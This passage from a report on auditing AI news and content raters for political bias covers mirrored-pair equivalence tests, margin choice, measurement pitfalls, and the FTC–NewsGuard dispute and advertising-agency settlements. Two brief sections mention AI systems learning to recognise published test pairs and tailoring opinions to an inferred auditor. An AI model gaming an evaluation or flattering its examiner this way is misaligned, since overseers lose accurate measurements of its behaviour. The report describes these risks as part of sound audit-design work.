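A gap in scores still doesn't prove bias. Zieky's example is a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally skilled men do. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but may be unfair in a test of general knowledge. ETS therefore requires people who did not work on the test, including some from outside ETS, to review the most uneven questions found after an exam. An auditor can do the same with the most uneven pairs, provided that the reviewers don't know which article the rater preferred, so they can't excuse whichever gaps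 they like.

### Equivalence testing

An auditor can check whether a rater treats left and right alike with equivalence testing, which Lakens (2017) recommends. The auditor chooses the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and the rater passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Many audits instead call a rater fair if they find no statistically significant difference. This is a mistake, because a test with too few articles can miss even a large difference.

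In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% interval for the average difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin:

interval = average difference ± 1.645 × standard deviation / √(number of pairs)

Suppose the margin is 0.25 points on the seven-point scale, left-wing articles score 0.10 points higher than their mirrors on average, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point.

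| Pairs | 90% interval | Statistically significant at the 5% level? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.13 to 0.33 | No | No |
| 200 | −0.02 to 0.22 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

With 50 pairs, the true difference could easily be 0.30, so the results aren't enough to show that the rater is fair. With 200 pairs, they are enough by this standard. With 1,000 pairs, the rater is clearly biased towards the left, but by less than the auditor decided would matter.

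This gives the operator a reason to run a larger test. With 50 pairs, a perfectly even-handed rater would pass only about 10% of the time, because the interval is almost as wide as the margin allows. With 200 pairs, it would pass about 94% of the time. The usual practice gives the operator the opposite incentive, because a small test is less likely to find a significant difference.

Vohra and Ravikiran show how this works with real data. In hiring, applications with names that signalled a Black applicant got ratings 0.047 points higher than the same applications with white-sounding names. The 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, just excluded zero, but the ratings narrowly passed because the data also ruled out a difference of 0.090, the margin fixed beforehand. For rankings, the hiring data ruled out a difference as large as the margin, but the lending and triage data did not. Those two results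 are inconclusive, and an auditor of political raters should be equally willing to report an inconclusive result.

### Choosing the margin

A margin needs a justification. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) counts how often LLM judges differ from people by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, so a margin of 0.25 is not unusual. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points out of 100, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

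It would be better to choose the margin by working out how a gap in scores would affect articles in use. Suppose one side's articles score 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator labels everything below 4 "poorly supported". About 16% of that side's articles get the label. If the rater takes 0.25 points off equally good articles from the other side, about 23% of those get it, which is over 40% more. A newspaper that lost those points would have reason to complain, even though 0.25 sounds small. A margin of 0.10 would be fairer for this use, but it requires many more pairs. To give a perfectly even-handed rater an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 860 pairs with a margin of 0.10, compared with about 137 with a margin of 0.25.

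The auditor has to publish the margin before seeing any scores. Otherwise, an operator whose interval ran from −0.13 to 0.33 could announce that only differences above 0.35 matter. For the same reason, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which takes its margins from the data, treats them only as bounds on how large an effect could be and does not claim equivalence.

The pass mark should apply to each topic as well as to the overall average. A rater that favoured the left by 0.6 points on abortion and the right by 0.6 points on taxes would have an average gap of zero. But 200 pairs spread over 20 topics is only 10 per topic, and each topic's interval would extend about 0.5 points either way, too wide for any topic to pass. Using 137 pairs per topic would require 2,740 pairs, or 164,400 human ratings if 30 people rated every article. That would be expensive but feasible, since Westwood,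 Grimmer and Hall collected slightly more ratings for their study of perceived slant.

### Comparing the rater with each camp

Mirrored pairs show whether the rater is even-handed, but not whether people on each side would accept its scores. To test acceptance, the auditor should compare the rater's scores separately with those of people on the left, in the centre and on the right, because a pooled comparison rewards a rater for agreeing with the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports simulations with two groups of human annotators, in proportions from 9:1 to 5:5, in which the pooled test favoured the model that labelled like the larger group.

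Sometimes no score can match every group's ratings. If Democrats give an article an average of 5 and Republicans give it an average of 3, no score is within 0.25 of both. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a person who gives an article a 5 might also consider a 4 reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* shows that forcing people to choose a single rating when they find several reasonable can heavily bias the comparison with an LLM judge. The auditor could instead ask panelists to mark every score they would accept. If most Democrats accept 4 to 6 and most Republicans accept 2 to 4, a 4 is acceptable to most people in both groups. If the ranges don't overlap, the operator can't claim that any score is acceptable across viewpoints, and should publish the disagreement.

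### How the measuring method changes the result

Most of the evidence comes from tests of models' own political opinions, so it applies to raters only by analogy. But it shows how easily a political test can measure something other than political opinion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. This popular questionnaire uses 62 statements to place people on an economic scale and a social one. The tests covered 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other details. The models mostly leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected their scores. Having a model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer also changed the results.

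Debevc and colleagues also found that a small model could look moderate because it hardly understood the questions. They had balanced the order of the options, so a model that answered at random, or always picked the first option, would average exactly at the centre. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found something similar with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They came out as centrist on questionnaires but mildly left-leaning by three other methods, perhaps because their questionnaire answers were often incoherent. In an audit of a rater, the weak versions of each article would expose this problem, since a rater that answered at random would not score them any lower.

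Agree-or-disagree questions are also weak because models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects free-text answers as well. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that opinion tests partly measure how a model adapts to whoever appears to be asking. Prompts should therefore leave out anything that suggests the questioner's politics.

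The language of a prompt may matter more than the choice of model. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against a proposal. Across 16 languages, prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the model did. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), average political stance ranged from −2.49 in Portuguese to +1.22 in Northern Sotho, both clearly different from zero. Translation can cause part of such a difference. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even official translations of a questionnaire may not measure quite the same thing, so its main design can't separate the model's behaviour from the wording. An auditor who translates mirrored pairs should therefore have native speakers from each camp check again that the pairs match.

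Changing the model version can also have a large effect on scores. Sunkavalli had 12 models mark student essays and compared older and newer versions of the same models. All five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Different models' scores also differed by as much as 219 points, even though they correlated about equally well with human marks. A shift that affects both sides equally would cancel out within a mirrored pair, but it would push more articles under a fixed cut-off. The auditor also can't assume that a shift affects both sides equally.

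Rerunning the whole test for every update would be expensive. Sunkavalli found that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes, and an operator could similarly rescore a fixed set of articles to learn when a new audit is due. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help, since it made the essay scores more stable but no more accurate.

The auditor should use the same pairs for every wording. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that rewording the instructions reversed a racial difference, with a raw effect of −0.32. But the groups had received different applications, and after the researchers corrected for this, the effect was −0.01.

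A pass applies only to the prompt wording, languages and model version the auditor tested. If a rater passes with the operator's own prompt but fails with two reasonable paraphrases of it, the operator can keep using that prompt but should not tell customers that the model is even-handed in general.

### Disputes without a true mirror

Some disputes, such as whether vaccines cause autism, have no fair mirror because one side has far better evidence.

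Swapping names doesn't always make two statements equivalent either. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave six models, all now old, pairs of statements that differed only in the politician or party named, and asked which was more plausible. The models favoured Democratic leaders 93.0% of the time and Republican leaders 6.2%. The gap is far too large to dismiss, but the Republicans included Richard Nixon, who resigned over Watergate. A model that rates "Nixon was dishonest" as more plausible than the same statement about Barack Obama may be reflecting the historical record rather than political bias.

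Using invented cities and people solves this problem when testing whether a rater applies its rubric evenly, but it can't show whether the rater judges real factual disputes correctly. To test that, the auditor needs blind checks of real claims against records. These checks can't settle a dispute unless both sides accept the records.

### Who judges the quality

The design depends on the panel's judgement of quality. As with expert ratings, if the rater fully shares a bias with the panel, b₂ will be zero and the bias will go unnoticed. ETS has the same problem because it matches students by their scores on a test that may itself be unfair. It responds by removing the questions that look uneven, recalculating the scores and matching students again. It also relies on other evidence that the test measures the right skills.

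An auditor can drop badly matched pairs and repeat the analysis. Publishing each camp's ratings lets readers see whether the match depends on one camp's ratings. Neither step removes a bias that all the camps share, so an operator that passes the test can claim at most that its rater is even-handed by a standard that the panel's left, centre and right all accepted.

### More than two camps

A test with two sides can also give misleading results. In Barmettler's study, two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. They seem to have been biased against change, which isn't a position on a left-right scale. In the Indian part of Kumar and colleagues' study, the models gave the governing party, the BJP, both the most favourable and the most unfavourable associations, so its average would be a poor measure of how they treated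 it. The centre also differs between countries, as Debevc and colleagues point out, so "centre" panelists recruited in the United States can't represent the centre in Sweden.

The auditor can add camps or divide the panel by trust in institutions, which seems to split people on subjects such as Covid. Two camps need only one comparison, but four need six and six need fifteen. At 137 pairs for each comparison, six camps would need 2,055 pairs for a single topic. No practical test will include every viewpoint, so the auditor should name the ones the test covered.

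### Training to the test

Once a test is public, developers can train a model to pass it. The Political Compass has been online since 2001, so its statements may well appear many times in a model's training data. Developers can also train directly for even treatment, as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) proposes.

Training on the test can improve a rater if it makes the rater more even-handed on articles it has never seen. But the rater may instead learn to recognise the test, or to give every political article a similar score. The weak versions guard against the second problem, because a rater that stopped distinguishing good articles from bad ones would fail on b₁.

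To guard against a model learning the test pairs, the auditor can publish the method, the margin and some sample pairs, keep the other pairs secret, and write new ones for each round. Comparing the gap on published pairs with the gap on new pairs would show whether a model had learned the published ones. The comparison won't catch a model that recognises the auditor's style of invented article, which is another reason to include real articles even though they are harder to match.

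## Who audits the raters

No organisation appears to audit AI content raters routinely across viewpoints. Several kinds of organisation check the raters, or the models behind them, but each lacks access, independence or the power to require changes.

| Who checks | Access | Who pays | What they have published | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Models, prompts and user conversations | The developer | Bias scores for their own models and some rivals' | Changes to their own models |
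| University groups | Public outputs, plus data that companies or volunteers share | Universities and grants | Individual studies | Nothing |
| Commercial evaluators | Public outputs, and whatever customers provide | Investors and customers | Forum AI has described its method but given no validation figures | Only what a contract allows |
| Rating firms | Published articles and outlets' replies | Subscribers, advertisers and AI developers | Criteria and ratings | Nothing directly, though a low score can cost an outlet advertising |
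| News organisations | Public outputs, interviews and documents | Readers, advertisers and owners | Individual tests and investigations | Nothing beyond publicity |
| Governments | Documents they can legally demand | Taxpayers | Rules, complaints and orders | Contract terms, fines and court orders |

AI developers have the best access to the models but also the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested chatbots' answers for political bias, but each used its own model as the grader, and neither has published a test of that grader on mirrored articles. Each company also decides when to run its test, what to change and which results to release.

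University groups have less to gain from a favorable result. Yang and Menczer's audit of nine models is the closest to an independent test of AI raters, but those models are already out of date, and nobody has to repeat the audit when a company releases a new model. Researchers may also depend on the rater for data. To study NewsGuard's scores in bulk, for example, they need a database that the company licenses.

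Forum AI, which calibrates LLM judges on the views of a bipartisan group of experts, could test more often. But its judges are AI raters too, and no one outside the company seems to have checked them. AI companies are also the natural customers for this kind of work, and an evaluator that rates a customer poorly may lose its business.

NewsGuard has a different conflict of interest. It sells its ratings to AI developers as well as to consumers and advertisers, according to R Street's *A First Amendment Win*, a think-tank article that sides with the company against the government. If NewsGuard audited an AI rater that used its ratings, the rater could do well by copying them.

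Reporters have occasionally forced raters to make corrections. NewsGuard dropped an example from its rating of the Free Beacon after a reporter at the paper produced evidence against the example. But the Free Beacon was challenging its own rating, and any outlet that investigates a rater may want to protect its own rating.

### Federal neutrality rules in the United States

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model should be nonpartisan and should not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may build in a partisan judgement only if the user asks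 for it or can easily see it.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, explained in December 2025 what vendors must show. They mainly have to supply documents:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the model works and how the developer tested it
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, such as details of the system prompt or the results of bias tests.

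Neither the order nor the guidance prescribes a test or a pass mark. One vendor could submit results from a test like Anthropic's, which compares the help each side gets, and another could submit results from a test like OpenAI's, which scores answers one at a time. The agency would have no common scale for comparing the two sets of results. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem can still lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

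Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, so what a vendor must show now depends largely on the agency and the contract. The rules apply to an AI rater only if it uses a large language model and an agency buys it, so they don't cover raters that newspapers or advertisers buy.

The order's idea of neutrality is also open to dispute. It names DEI as a dogma but gives no example from the right. Its general rule would also bar a model from favouring a conservative dogma, but an official has to decide what counts as one.

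### Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act

European law requires independent audits of platforms, but not of raters. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large, and each must pay an outside firm to audit its compliance every year. The firm can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditors access to its data and premises and later publish their report. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

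These audits can cover an AI rater built into a platform. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services pose to elections, public debate and media pluralism, including risks from the systems that rank and moderate posts. On X, those systems could include the models that decide which draft notes reach volunteers. But an auditor mainly checks whether X assessed the risks properly and took reasonable steps to reduce them, so X could pass without anyone testing whether the models treat left-wing and right-wing notes alike.

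The Act's rules on data access are more promising. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request a very large platform's internal data to study these risks. A research team could request a classifier's scores on a sample of political posts, then assess the posts themselves without seeing the scores. The Commission has shown it will enforce data access. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

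These rules mostly don't cover raters outside the platforms. NewsGuard, Forum AI and the Los Angeles Times's Insights do not qualify as "very large" platforms. If a platform used NewsGuard's scores to rank posts, an auditor could examine how the platform used them, but the Act would not require an audit of NewsGuard.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demand to NewsGuard

The closest thing to a government audit of a rater has been the investigation of NewsGuard by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. Conservatives have long complained about NewsGuard's nine published criteria.

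FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticized NewsGuard before he led the agency. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in November 2024, when he was a commissioner, he accused NewsGuard on X of having "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he called for an investigation and said the company "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets.

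On May 20, 2025, the FTC, led by Ferguson, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered the company's methods, ratings, customers, communications and finances going back to the start of 2018, the year NewsGuard began. An auditor looking for bias would want some of this, especially the methods and each rating's history, but would have little use for subscribers' names.

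NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages and met with FTC staff at least ten times. In January 2026, the staff said five requests were still outstanding and narrowed four of them. The next day, NewsGuard petitioned the commission to cancel the whole demand.

The FTC refused in March to quash its civil investigative demand. Ferguson explains in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the investigation is about advertising boycotts. Competition law lets an advertiser avoid any website, but it can forbid competing companies from agreeing to avoid the same ones. The FTC wanted to know whether advertisers and ad agencies had used shared lists of unsafe sites to coordinate a boycott.

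Against the charge of retaliation, Ferguson argues that NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands, and that the others had not published the same ratings. He says his public comments described a legitimate enforcement priority. He also points out that NewsGuard had not reported changing anything it published in the nine months since the demand arrived.

The number of demands shows that the investigation was about more than NewsGuard, but it doesn't rule out a political motive, because the FTC could have chosen several targets for their views. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, received a similar demand. A district court blocked that demand in August 2025 after finding that the FTC had probably retaliated against the group for its reporting, and a federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit, 2025) left the block in place that October. Ferguson replies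 that Media Matters, unlike NewsGuard, could point to an article that had supposedly provoked the FTC.

The way the commission decided the petition is harder to defend. The only other commissioner had recused himself, so Ferguson in effect ruled alone on a complaint about his own motives.

### The orders on advertising agencies

The FTC was also restricting who could use ratings like NewsGuard's. The average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to an industry study that NewsGuard cites. Agencies can't inspect every site, so many rely on ratings.

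In June 2025, the FTC conditionally approved a merger between two of the largest advertising agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic Group. The draft conditions barred the merged company from agreeing with others to steer advertising according to political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, which has a low NewsGuard score, objected in a letter that Omnicom could still use biased rating organisations.

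The final version, in September, also defined political viewpoints to include opinions about whether news reporting is true or whether a publisher meets journalistic standards, which covers most of what NewsGuard rates. NewsGuard says that only Newsmax and groups Newsmax funds had asked for such a change. Ferguson also cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News. He justifies the condition by saying that a merger leaves fewer competitors, which makes a boycott easier to organise.

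NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the demand and the merger condition violate the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, and that the demand is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep advertisers away from unsuitable sites, too little to make it a plausible target for a competition inquiry. With so small a share, NewsGuard probably couldn't force a boycott on anyone, but large agencies could still organise one around its list.

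NewsGuard also quotes a 2025 interview in which Ferguson said that regulators "can cost you a lot of money" and that the easiest response is "Do what we say". The FTC replied that the company had mischaracterised his remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and settled with them the same day. PYMNTS's *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts* reports the allegation that from 2018 the agencies had worked through trade associations to impose common standards on "misinformation". WPP's settlement, the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), contains no admission of wrongdoing. It has three main parts:

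- WPP can't agree with other agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or political commentary.
- WPP can't rely on lists or ratings based on political viewpoint, truthfulness or outside journalistic standards to decide where a client's ads go.
- WPP can use such ratings if the client expressly asks for them.

The first part is ordinary competition law. The second goes much further, because it applies even when WPP has agreed nothing with its competitors. It also treats a judgement that a story is false as a kind of political viewpoint. The definition applies whether a person or a machine does the rating, so an AI rater that scored news for accuracy would face the same limit.

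Under the exception for clients, an advertiser that wants NewsGuard's ratings can still get them. But WPP can't make using them its standard practice, and most advertisers may never think to ask for them.

The day after the settlement, the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying the settlement had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made things worse by extending the merger condition to three more agencies. The FTC later reached a similar court-approved settlement with Havas, which it called the last of the "Big Six" agencies.

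### Where the lawsuit stands

NewsGuard had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the FTC from enforcing the demand or the Omnicom condition while the case continued. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied the request soon after the withdrawal because the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory couldn't undo. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reports that she had also seemed unsure whether NewsGuard could challenge the demand as an enforcement action.

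NewsGuard appealed immediately. In June it told the D.C. Circuit that the investigation had restricted its speech by burdening it financially, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). In October, a panel of judges asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger condition had caused, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

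The harm is easier to see in NewsGuard's business than in its journalism. The company says its legal costs approached 30% of its advertising-services revenue, and that a long-standing client which did a lot of business with Omnicom and IPG decided not to renew its contract.

According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC settled with the group in May 2026, withdrew its demand and promised never to issue a similar one. The group calls this a "complete and total victory". NewsGuard has no such promise, and the orders on the agencies remain in force, including WPP's, which lasts ten years.

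### When an audit becomes viewpoint control

Suppose a government auditor ran a careful test with mirrored pairs and found that a rater took 0.3 points off conservative articles. Publishing the result would add to the debate, but ordering the rater to close the gap would mean telling a private company what opinion to hold of those articles.

American courts have given raters some protection. In 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed a defamation suit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, and held that NewsGuard's ratings were protected opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the government may not try to "un-bias" private expression. NewsGuard therefore argues that even if its ratings did disfavour conservatives, the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional.

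The FTC responds that much of NewsGuard's business is commerce. Ferguson says that when NewsGuard licenses its ratings to advertisers for a fee, it acts like a business consultant. He uses the comparison mainly to argue that NewsGuard lacks a journalist's right to withhold documents, and he assumes for the sake of argument that some of its work is protected speech. Charging a fee doesn't settle whether the work is journalism, since newspapers charge too. But a private report for one advertiser looks less like journalism than a rating that any subscriber can read.

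Operators of AI raters may face a tradeoff in how they describe their scores. Presenting the scores as editorial opinion strengthens an operator's claim to protection as speech, but the more it advertises them as objective measurements, the more they resemble a product claim that a regulator could check. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the operator really ran the test it advertises, and wouldn't have to decide which articles are fair to do so.

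The courts' decision won't show whether NewsGuard's scores are fair, because the law can protect a company from government punishment whether or not its ratings are biased. The FTC collected many documents, but it doesn't seem to have published any finding on whether NewsGuard treats left-wing and right-wing outlets alike.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the rubric and the scores. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and weights, and gives subscribers a "Nutrition Label" showing each site's result on every criterion, with evidence. Outsiders can then trace a disputed score to a particular criterion. An AI rater would also have to publish its prompt and model version, because a single sentence in a prompt can change which side the scores favour. But a published rubric doesn't show whether the rater applies it evenly.

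Giving publishers a right of reply is a good way to catch factual mistakes. NewsGuard prints sites' relevant comments alongside their ratings, and it says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with it. An AI rater that scores thousands of articles a day couldn't discuss each one, but its operator could let publishers appeal to a person and report how often each side's appeals succeed. Publishers should also be free to stay silent without penalty. Objection, the company that took paid complaints about journalism, planned to mark down reporters who didn't cooperate. But a reply can't reveal a small bias against one side, because each publisher sees the problem only from its own position.

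An audit team from opposed camps could find that kind of bias. NewsGuard says that within a few months one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias in their favour. Each group had written its own report. If the two had worked together, they would have had to agree on the outlets, measures and margin before seeing any results, and neither could easily have dismissed the findings. Opposed auditors might still share assumptions that other people reject. They might also fail to agree on a test, in which case they should publish what they disagreed about.

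Such an audit also needs money from someone who can't influence the result. Under the WPP settlement, WPP must employ and pay a monitor for up to five years to check that it follows the order, but it needs the FTC's consent to dismiss the monitor for anything short of serious misconduct. A rater could pay an auditor on similar terms, with trustees from both camps taking the FTC's role. Giving that role to a government agency would bring back the problem of viewpoint control, and the FTC's chairman can end the WPP arrangement whenever he decides it is no longer needed.

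Separate funding helps least by itself, since an independent auditor with a poor test will still miss the bias. The joint team helps most, provided it can run its own articles through the rater with the operator's real prompt. It would also cost the most, probably too much for a small rating company.

The advertisers, newspapers and AI companies that buy a rater's scores could share the cost of an audit. Unlike university researchers, they can also enforce the result. A newspaper could write into its contract that it will stop using the scores if a joint audit finds a gap between left and right larger than the agreed margin.
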